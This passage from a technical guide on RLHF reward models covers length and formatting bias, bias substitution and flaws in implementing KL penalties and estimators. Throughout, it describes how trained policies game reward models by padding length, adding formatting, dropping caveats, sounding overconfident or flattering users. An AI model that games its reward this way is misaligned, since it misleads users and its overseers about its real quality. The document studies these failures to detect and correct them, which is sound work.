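The oldest remedy is to collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model on them. Anthropic did this roughly every week in 2022. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of answers. Llama 3, in 2024, also went through several rounds of training, each ending in DPO.

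*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares ways of scheduling this work. In its periodic version, each round adds 25,600 comparisons of the latest policy's answers. The reward model and the policy then restart from their initial states and train on all the comparisons collected so far. Shorter rounds give better results but take more computation, because both models are retrained every round.

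Their online version avoids this by making small updates to both models after every 64 comparisons. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any answer it has sampled. With a further method for choosing informative pairs, a 9-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The other changes contributed to this tenfold saving, so it is unclear how much came from fresh answers. A large reward model simulated the raters, so the saving might differ with human raters.

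Frequent updates can also damage a reward model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that simple online updating soon drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates fixed the problem. A team that updates its reward model should therefore test every version on both old and new pairs, and score a fixed set of answers with each version, because retraining can shift the zero point of the scores.

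### Updates without new labels

Reweighting the old data costs much less than relabelling. In the TL;DR experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, training with three rounds of reweighting took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so that the scores can adjust as the policy changes, with little extra computation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that learns to write critiques of answers. A second model scores the critiques. At each step, it trains on the examples that have human feedback, then scores those that don't.

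Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the reward model's own scores as labels. For each prompt, the reward model estimates the average score of the policy's answers. They label answers good if they score clearly above this average and bad if they score clearly below it, then train the reward model to separate the two groups further. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after more training on existing preference data. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark with an AI judge, up from 51.7% with the original. A simpler version that used the plain average of the sampled scores lowered accuracy to about 69%.

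The benefit for human preferences is less certain. On the benchmark built from Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose only from 68.4% to 68.6% with one policy and fell to 67.5% with another. The method also has no outside source of correction. If the reward model in the invented example labelled the final policy's answers this way, it would mark the more detailed ones as good, and training on those labels would strengthen its preference for detail. A few hundred human labels on the latest policy's answers would expose that mistake.

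## Is the reward model paying for length and formatting?

The reward model in the last invented example learned to favour detail because it could measure nothing else. Real reward models can measure much more, but they often learn to favour length, bold text and lists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

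### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than chance. This is partly sensible, because a longer answer may contain more of what they need. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the tendency in three preference datasets. The longer answer won 55.7% of human comparisons collected for WebGPT, 59.6% of comparisons between technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% of comparisons in a set of synthetic dialogues.

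The reward models trained on these data learned a much stronger link. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.55 to 0.72, depending on the dataset. Singhal and colleagues think this happens because length is easy to learn. Their reward models still had low confidence on most training pairs after several passes over the data. Where confidence was high, the models mostly chose the longer answer, including in most of their confident mistakes. They may therefore have learned to reward length from a small number of easy pairs, and learned little from the harder ones.

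More data of the same kind won't fix a reward model's bias toward length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this bias as a causal problem in which length influences raters' choices directly and also correlates with quality. A larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect but doesn't separate its parts.

A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all list formatting from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same answer without one. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs, where an unbiased model should choose the list about 50% of the time. The reward model chose the list 51% of the time without the added pairs and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7% of the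 data. The same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. In ordinary data, answers that differ in formatting also differ in other ways, so the same number of pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

### An example with 95% accuracy

In this invented example, each test pair has one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and people always prefer the strong model's. Answers are either 200 or 400 words long. The strong model writes 400 words 75% of the time, and the weak model 20% of the time. The reward model gives 1 point for the strong model's better content and 2 points for the extra 200 words.

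The reward model ranks a pair wrongly only when the strong model's answer is short and the weak model's is long. This happens in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of pairs, so the reward model is 95% accurate even though it gives length twice as much weight as content.

| Test pairs | Share of all pairs | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won | 60% | 100% |
| Both answers the same length | 35% | 100% |
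| Shorter answer won | 5% | 0% |

Suppose a team trains the weak model with this reward model, and only the length of its answers changes, because writing 400 words is easier to learn than writing better content. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{2/0.5}$, or about 55. The share of long answers rises from 20% to 93%, and the average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.9, at a KL distance of only 1.3 nats. If people prefer the shorter of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the trained policy wins 43% of comparisons with its starting model.

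The longer answer wins far more often in this example's test set than in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. If the longer answer won 60% of pairs and the shorter answer won the other 40%, a reward model with 95% accuracy would have to get at least 87.5% of the shorter winners right. A reward model can therefore have 95% accuracy and a strong length bias if the test set contains few shorter winners, as can happen when it compares strong models with weak ones, or if the bias matters mainly for answers that are longer or more heavily formatted than almost any in the test set. A policy can still learn to write such answers.

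### What training does with the bias

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters on all three datasets. On the WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. Improvement within bins accounted for 53% of the total gain on technical questions, 27% on dialogues, and 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

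They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only how close an answer is to a target length $L$:

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

Simulated annotators built from language models compared the trained policies with their starting models. The last column of this table shows the result for the longest of eight answers drawn from the starting model.

| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward model | Win rate, length formula | Win rate, longest of eight |
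|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the gains. On WebGPT and the dialogues, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer answers on average than the policy trained with the formula, but they won less often, so the annotators weren't simply choosing the longer answer. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, which led the policy to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on the dialogues.

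These results date from 2023, and they are weaker evidence about a reward model with 95% accuracy, because the learned reward models were 61.5% to 80% accurate. But training can still make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained the Qwen3-8B model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to each prompt instead of using a value model. On a chatbot benchmark, its answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the reward to take length into account, answers grew only to 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

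Training on new answers from the policy makes formatting biases worse. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with PPO and iterative DPO, which both train on such answers. Both produced more bold text and lists than ordinary DPO. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had amplified the bias about as much as ordinary DPO did with 60,000.

### Some newer reward models penalise length

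Developers have since tried to train reward models that don't favour length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models using school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution from a language model. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had the language model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the lengthened version.

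All five reward models showed a significant difference in how often they chose the correct solution when it was long. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance when the correct solution was of normal length but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer reward models were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was long. Training a policy with one of these could push it towards answers that are too short.

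Other reward models still favour length. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, collected 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which one answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, but the user chose the other. Five reward models agreed with these votes only 32.8% of the time on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. Since the bias can run in either direction, a team has to measure it in its own reward model before trying to correct it.

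### How to check a run

The easiest check is to compare the policy's answers before and after training, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The team records the average length and the share of answers with lists, bold text, headings and emojis. If none of these has changed much, length and formatting probably aren't the main cause of the drop in human ratings. A large change is worth investigating but doesn't prove they are the cause, because longer answers can be better, and errors in PPO's value model can also change length.

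A regression can estimate how much of the gain in reward goes with length. The team draws, say, 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts from the starting model and scores them. It then subtracts each prompt's average score and average length, and fits a line to what remains:

$$r_{ij} - \bar r_i = b\,(\ell_{ij} - \bar\ell_i) + \text{error}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ and $\ell_{ij}$ are the score and length of answer $j$ to prompt $i$, and the slope $b$ is the extra reward per word. Multiplying $b$ by the change in average length estimates how much of the reward gain is associated with length. In the invented example, the weak model's answers all have equal content, so $b$ is 0.01 points per word. Training raised the average length by 146 words, from 240 to 386, so the estimate is 1.46 points, which is the whole gain.

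Subtracting the averages matters because a hard question may get long answers with low scores, so a regression on all answers together can hide a preference for length within each prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a published length correction. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now penalised length, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

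Plotting the scores against length also helps, because a single slope can describe the relationship badly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly.

Longer answers to a prompt may also have better content, so even a steep slope doesn't prove that the reward model rewards length itself. The team can separate the two effects by editing answers without changing their content. Zhang and colleagues did this for formatting. For example, they collected 200 answers that contained bold text and removed only the bold. One reward model, FsfairX, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs, but scored the version with emojis higher in only 15%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 7 percentage points. To test length, a language model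 can expand or shorten each answer, but someone should check that it hasn't added or removed any facts.

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66. Leading reward models in 2024 averaged only 46.6% accuracy when the wrong answer had the richer style.

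A team can also use its original test set to compare accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer answer with accuracy on pairs where they chose the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues' reward model was 70.1% accurate overall, but 80.7% accurate on the first group and only 56.9% on the second. Pairs of nearly equal length show whether the reward model can judge content at all, but not whether length overrides content, which is why the reward model in the invented example could score perfectly on them.

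A reward model will normally be somewhat less accurate on pairs where the shorter answer won if most people tend to prefer longer answers and individual votes are noisy. Suppose most people would prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a single vote matches the majority 80% of the time. A perfect reward model, which always picks the majority's choice, would agree with 86% of the votes for longer answers but only 73% of the votes for shorter ones, because a larger share of the votes for shorter answers go against the majority. Its accuracy on votes for shorter answers would fall below 50% only if the majority preferred the longer answer in over 80% of pairs. This noise could explain part of the gap that Zhao and colleagues found, but it probably can't explain an average accuracy of 32.8% on the Chatbot Arena votes for shorter answers. Having several people relabel the pairs where the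 shorter answer won would reduce the noise.

The last check uses the human evaluation itself. A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how this works: a regression predicts people's or judges' preferences partly from length, and the length term is then left out. In its simplest form, the regression is

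$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = a + b\,(\ell_{\text{trained}} - \ell_{\text{start}})$$

where $w$ is the chance that the trained policy wins and $b$ is now the effect of each extra word on the log-odds. Setting the length difference to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of $\sigma(a)$. In the invented example this is 50%, compared with a raw win rate of 43%, so the extra length accounts for the whole drop. If the controlled rate had also been 43%, the team would have had to look for another cause.

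*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this adjustment raised the AlpacaEval benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But the estimate becomes unreliable if almost every answer from the trained policy is longer than the starting model's, because the regression then has few comparisons at equal length.

### Length penalties

The simplest fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each word. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.01 points per word removes the bias exactly. A penalty of 0.02 makes the reward model deduct 2 points for a long answer, so it ranks the strong model's long answers below the weak model's short ones, and accuracy falls from 95% to 40%.

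In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested three corrections for length or formatting bias on the reward model FsfairX, using RM-Bench. The first is a length penalty. The second, local regression, estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts it from the score. The third, their own method, finds neurons whose activity varies with length or formatting and fixes that activity at a typical value.

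| Correction | Accuracy, right answer has richer style | Accuracy, same style | Accuracy, wrong answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| Length penalty | 82% | 77% | 60% |
| Local regression | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Fixed neurons | 89% | 76% | 49% |

Local regression reversed the bias instead of removing it, and fixing the neurons barely changed this reward model. The length penalty did best overall, but its effect on trained policies was mixed. Shinoda and colleagues used each version of the reward model to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the resulting policies' answers with its own. The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 44.0%, but lowered the raw win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. Whether the penalty helped depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers reflects something users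 want rather than bias.

Penalties can also interfere with training. When Singhal and colleagues added one to PPO, the reward did not rise on two of their three datasets. On the third, the policy won 44% of comparisons against a policy trained with ordinary PPO.

### Changing the data or the reward model

Balancing the preference data addresses the problem before the reward model is trained. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs in which the longer answer won until, at each difference in length, longer and shorter answers won equally often. On technical questions, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with it won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, using 148 tokens per answer instead of 257. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model close to chance, at 52.6%. On the dialogues, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62,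 so the reward model must have learned to favor length in some other way.

Deleting all formatted answers removes even more data. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their pairs when they deleted every answer with bold text or lists. The bias almost disappeared, but accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Giving the reward model two outputs, or heads, whose sum predicts people's choices worked better. Training pushes one head to track the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, so the policy can later train on the second head alone. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. In all four categories of the test, accuracy improved or stayed within about a point of the original reward model's. The method requires retraining the reward model, and it only corrects for features that someone has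 thought to measure.

Zhao and colleagues also retrain the reward model, but they first fit a curve to the relation between length and reward, so the correction per word can vary. The reward model's overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%, while the accuracy gap between pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one shrank from 24 points to 8. In best-of-8 tests, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for a length penalty. Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead sort answers into bins by length and train the reward model to produce similar scores in every bin. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, this method also removes some of the reward for quality.

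A trained reward model can be corrected without full retraining. Liu, Miao and colleagues edit only its last layer, which converts the model's internal activity into a score. They estimate how that activity changes with each of seven features, including length, formatting and confidence, then reduce the weight on whichever features matter most for a new set of answers. Average accuracy on their Chatbot Arena pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Any shift towards shorter answers raises accuracy on these pairs, so the result can't show whether the correction went too far.

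The results from training are more convincing. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the quality of their answers out of 10. With the edited reward model, the Qwen3-4B policy averaged 285 words instead of 331 and scored 4.53 instead of 4.29. The Llama policy's answers also became shorter, with almost no change in quality.

### When people want a longer answer

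All of these methods risk removing length that people value. Zhao and colleagues point out that users sometimes ask for more detail, and people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one. A flat penalty applies equally whether the user asked for a full report or a date.

A team can estimate how long people want answers to be by sorting its prompts into types, such as factual questions, explanations and long documents. For each type, raters compare short and long answers that are equally accurate. If they prefer the long answers for some types, the correction for length should be weaker there. Zhao and colleagues mention ALBM, a method that adjusts the reward according to the prompt. The team should also check the results for each type after retraining, because the average can look fine even if long documents have become too short.

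### Bias substitution

Removing the reward for length can lead the policy to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution and produced it in a small experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a strong reward model from the Skywork family, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

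As the penalty increased from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

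The likely reason is that caveats add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to give them lower scores. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, all five reward models scored a wrong answer stated directly higher than the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from shorter responses, if the policy does less reasoning before it answers.

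Flattery is another possible substitute. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery, but flattery didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

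A reward model benchmark can't rule out these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another, depending on the starting model, even though its results on a fixed set of test answers are identical in both cases. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

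They recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. The team should measure correctness, length, stated confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. It should also compare the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. If the scores spread half as widely, the same $\beta$ acts like a KL penalty twice as strong, and the policy may improve only because it has moved less from the starting model.

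## Was the KL penalty too weak, or wrongly implemented?

The strength of the KL penalty depends on how large $\beta$ is compared with the differences between the reward model's scores, so the same $\beta$ can be a strong penalty with one reward model and almost no penalty with another.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

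The earlier examples used its exact solution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

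The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL distance in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ gives only the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy.

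If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1/\beta}$. If A was originally a million times rarer than B, then with $\beta$ = 0.5 the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and A is still about 135,000 times rarer. With $\beta$ = 0.05 the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and A becomes about 485 times as common as B.

### Beta and the scale of the scores

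Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as dividing $\beta$ by 10, and it leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged. A team therefore can't judge a value of $\beta$ without knowing how widely the scores spread.

High accuracy can make the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that gives one answer in a typical pair a 70% chance of being preferred scores it 0.85 points above the other. At 95%, the gap is 2.9 points. If a team reuses $\beta$ from a project with the first reward model when training with the second, the penalty is about 3.5 times weaker relative to the reward. The true difference may be smaller, because easy test pairs have wider gaps than two answers from the same policy.

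The relevant spread is $\sigma_r$, the standard deviation of the scores over the reference model's answers to one prompt. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the average score under $\pi^*$ is $\sigma_r^2/\beta$ higher than under the reference model, at a KL distance of $\sigma_r^2/(2\beta^2)$ from it.

| Beta, in standard deviations of the score | Rise in average score | KL distance |
|---|---|---|
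| 1 | 1 standard deviation | 0.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 2 standard deviations | 2 nats |
| 0.2 | 5 standard deviations | 12.5 nats |
| 0.05 | 20 standard deviations | 200 nats |

The last row is unrealistic because a reward model is unlikely to give any answer a score 20 standard deviations above average. When $\beta$ is this small, the penalty hardly matters, and the length of training limits the drift.

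GRPO usually divides each score by the standard deviation of its group of answers, so rescaling the reward model has no effect if the KL penalty is separate from the score. But a prompt whose answers differ by 0.01 points gets the same standardised scores as one whose answers differ by 10.

### What a working penalty does

Gao and colleagues also trained their policy with several strengths of KL penalty, keeping the reward model the same size. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off earlier. But gold reward at any given KL distance was the same for every penalty strength, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty also raised proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

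If this holds in a team's own run, an earlier checkpoint should be about as good as a new run with a larger $\beta$, and using it takes much less compute. The result may not be general. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty removed the over-optimisation that remained with an ensemble, with almost no loss of gold reward.

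Even where a KL penalty helps, it can't correct the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximises the same faulty scores, only within a smaller region. A weak penalty therefore rarely fully explains a drop in human ratings.

Some teams have no KL penalty because they copied a recipe for training reasoning models. Recent recipes with rule-based rewards drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026). The paper warns that dropping it when the reward comes from a learned reward model or an AI judge risks reward hacking.

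They instead penalise the size of the policy gradient. They argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a lot. In one run on school mathematics with an AI judge, the gradient grew just as true reward collapsed. In their experiments this penalty worked better than a KL penalty, including in RLHF with GPT judging the answers. But their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. It also doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward model is wrong, which a general preference for long answers might produce.

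### When reward errors have heavy tails

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while keeping the KL distance as small as one likes.

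For example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur in one answer out of 100 million. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers gains at least 10 points of average reward at a KL distance of only about 0.01 nats. Errors above a million give the same gain at 0.00015 nats, because they only have to occur once in 100,000 answers. With a light tail, such as a chance of $e^{-t}$ of an error above $t$, gaining 10 points this way would take about 10 nats, however extreme the errors were.

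In this example, the policy answers as before 999 times in 1,000, so its win rate against the starting model would stay close to 50%. Heavy tails are therefore a better explanation when the reward rises sharply but the answers don't improve than when people like the answers less.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true reward by any amount if true reward has no upper limit and the error has a light tail and is independent of true reward. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice. Independence fails, for instance, if the answers a reward model overrates are also worse than average.

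To see whether real reward models' scores have light or heavy tails, the researchers used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The best string they found when searching for very high scores got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02.

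This evidence covers two reward models, one of which has 1.4 billion parameters. A team can repeat the first test by scoring tens of thousands of the reference model's answers and plotting the logarithm of the share of answers above each score. A line that keeps getting flatter towards the right suggests a heavy tail. Capping the reward removes the problem.

### How much drift the preference data can support

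Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on KL distance from the size of the preference dataset. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL distance allowed, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true reward, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are independent and normal, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

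The two terms come from separate arguments. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference model can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with access to every true reward. Separately, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

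Aouad and colleagues also construct a case where the gain comes within a constant factor of the limit, so the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of $\min(\log M, K)$. They recommend setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data. A larger $K$ doesn't raise the limit on true reward, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

With 100,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 11.5 nats if $p = 1$ and 6.9 nats if $p = 1/100$. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats, which raises the highest possible gain by about 10% if $p = 1$. The over-optimised summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues was at about 250 nats, which by this rule would have needed over $10^{108}$ comparisons.

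Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and measured the highest gold reward each could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root of $M$ explained 80.3%, so the data barely distinguish the first two. The experiments used best-of-n and an approximation to $\pi^*$, without training a policy or collecting human ratings. PPO uses more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, and nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The rule therefore gives only a rough starting point for $K$, and a team still needs human ratings to find the peak.

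### Three estimators of KL distance

A KL penalty can also fail because of how the code computes it. Calculating KL distance exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so training code estimates it from sampled ones. In the usual RLHF method, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the code subtracts a penalty from each token's reward. The penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The code then adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

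That logarithm is the simplest of three common estimators, which John Schulman compared in a blog post. With $\rho = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = \log \rho \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2 \qquad k_3 = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1 + \log \rho$$

The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over the policy's own answers equal the KL distance exactly, and the average of $k_2$ is close to it when the two models are similar. Many developers prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually less noisy than $k_1$.

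An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a correct gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each answer and how often each answer occurs. For $k_1$ or $k_3$, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

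The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts, one from how the estimate changes on fixed samples and one from how the policy's sampling probabilities change. Code that puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it gets only the first part, while code that subtracts the estimate from the reward gets only the second.

For $k_1$, the first part is zero. The reference model doesn't change, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi(y)$, and

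$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A run with $k_1$ in the loss can therefore have a positive $\beta$ and a correct KL curve in its logs but no working penalty, because the extra term adds only noise to the gradient.

Putting $k_3$ in the loss gives, on average, the gradient of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ instead of the intended $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting $k_2$ in the loss gives the right gradient, although $k_2$ is a slightly biased estimate of the KL itself.

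A small example shows the size of these errors. The reference model gives each of the two possible answers half the time. The policy gives the first with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, currently 80%. A positive gradient means the penalty pulls the policy back towards 50%.

| Method | Average estimate | Average gradient, in the loss | Average gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL distance | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
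| $k_1$ | 0.19 | 0 | 0.22 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes this policy further from the reference model. The rarer answer has the larger $k_3$, so training makes it even rarer.

The swapped KL distance also gives much less protection against rare flaws. When the flaw rose from one answer in 10,000 to one in two, the intended KL distance was 3.9 nats. The swapped distance would be only about 0.69 nats, even if the flaw had started out far rarer. Suppose a flawed answer has a reference probability of 1% and scores one point higher than all others. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the intended penalty would limit it to 7% of the policy's answers, but the swapped one would let it reach 51%. These figures treat each answer as a single choice, and would differ somewhat with a separate $k_3$ term for every token.

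### Experiments with misplaced penalties

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and position | Result |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable, best scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable at several values of beta, otherwise much like no penalty |
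| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable, lower scores |

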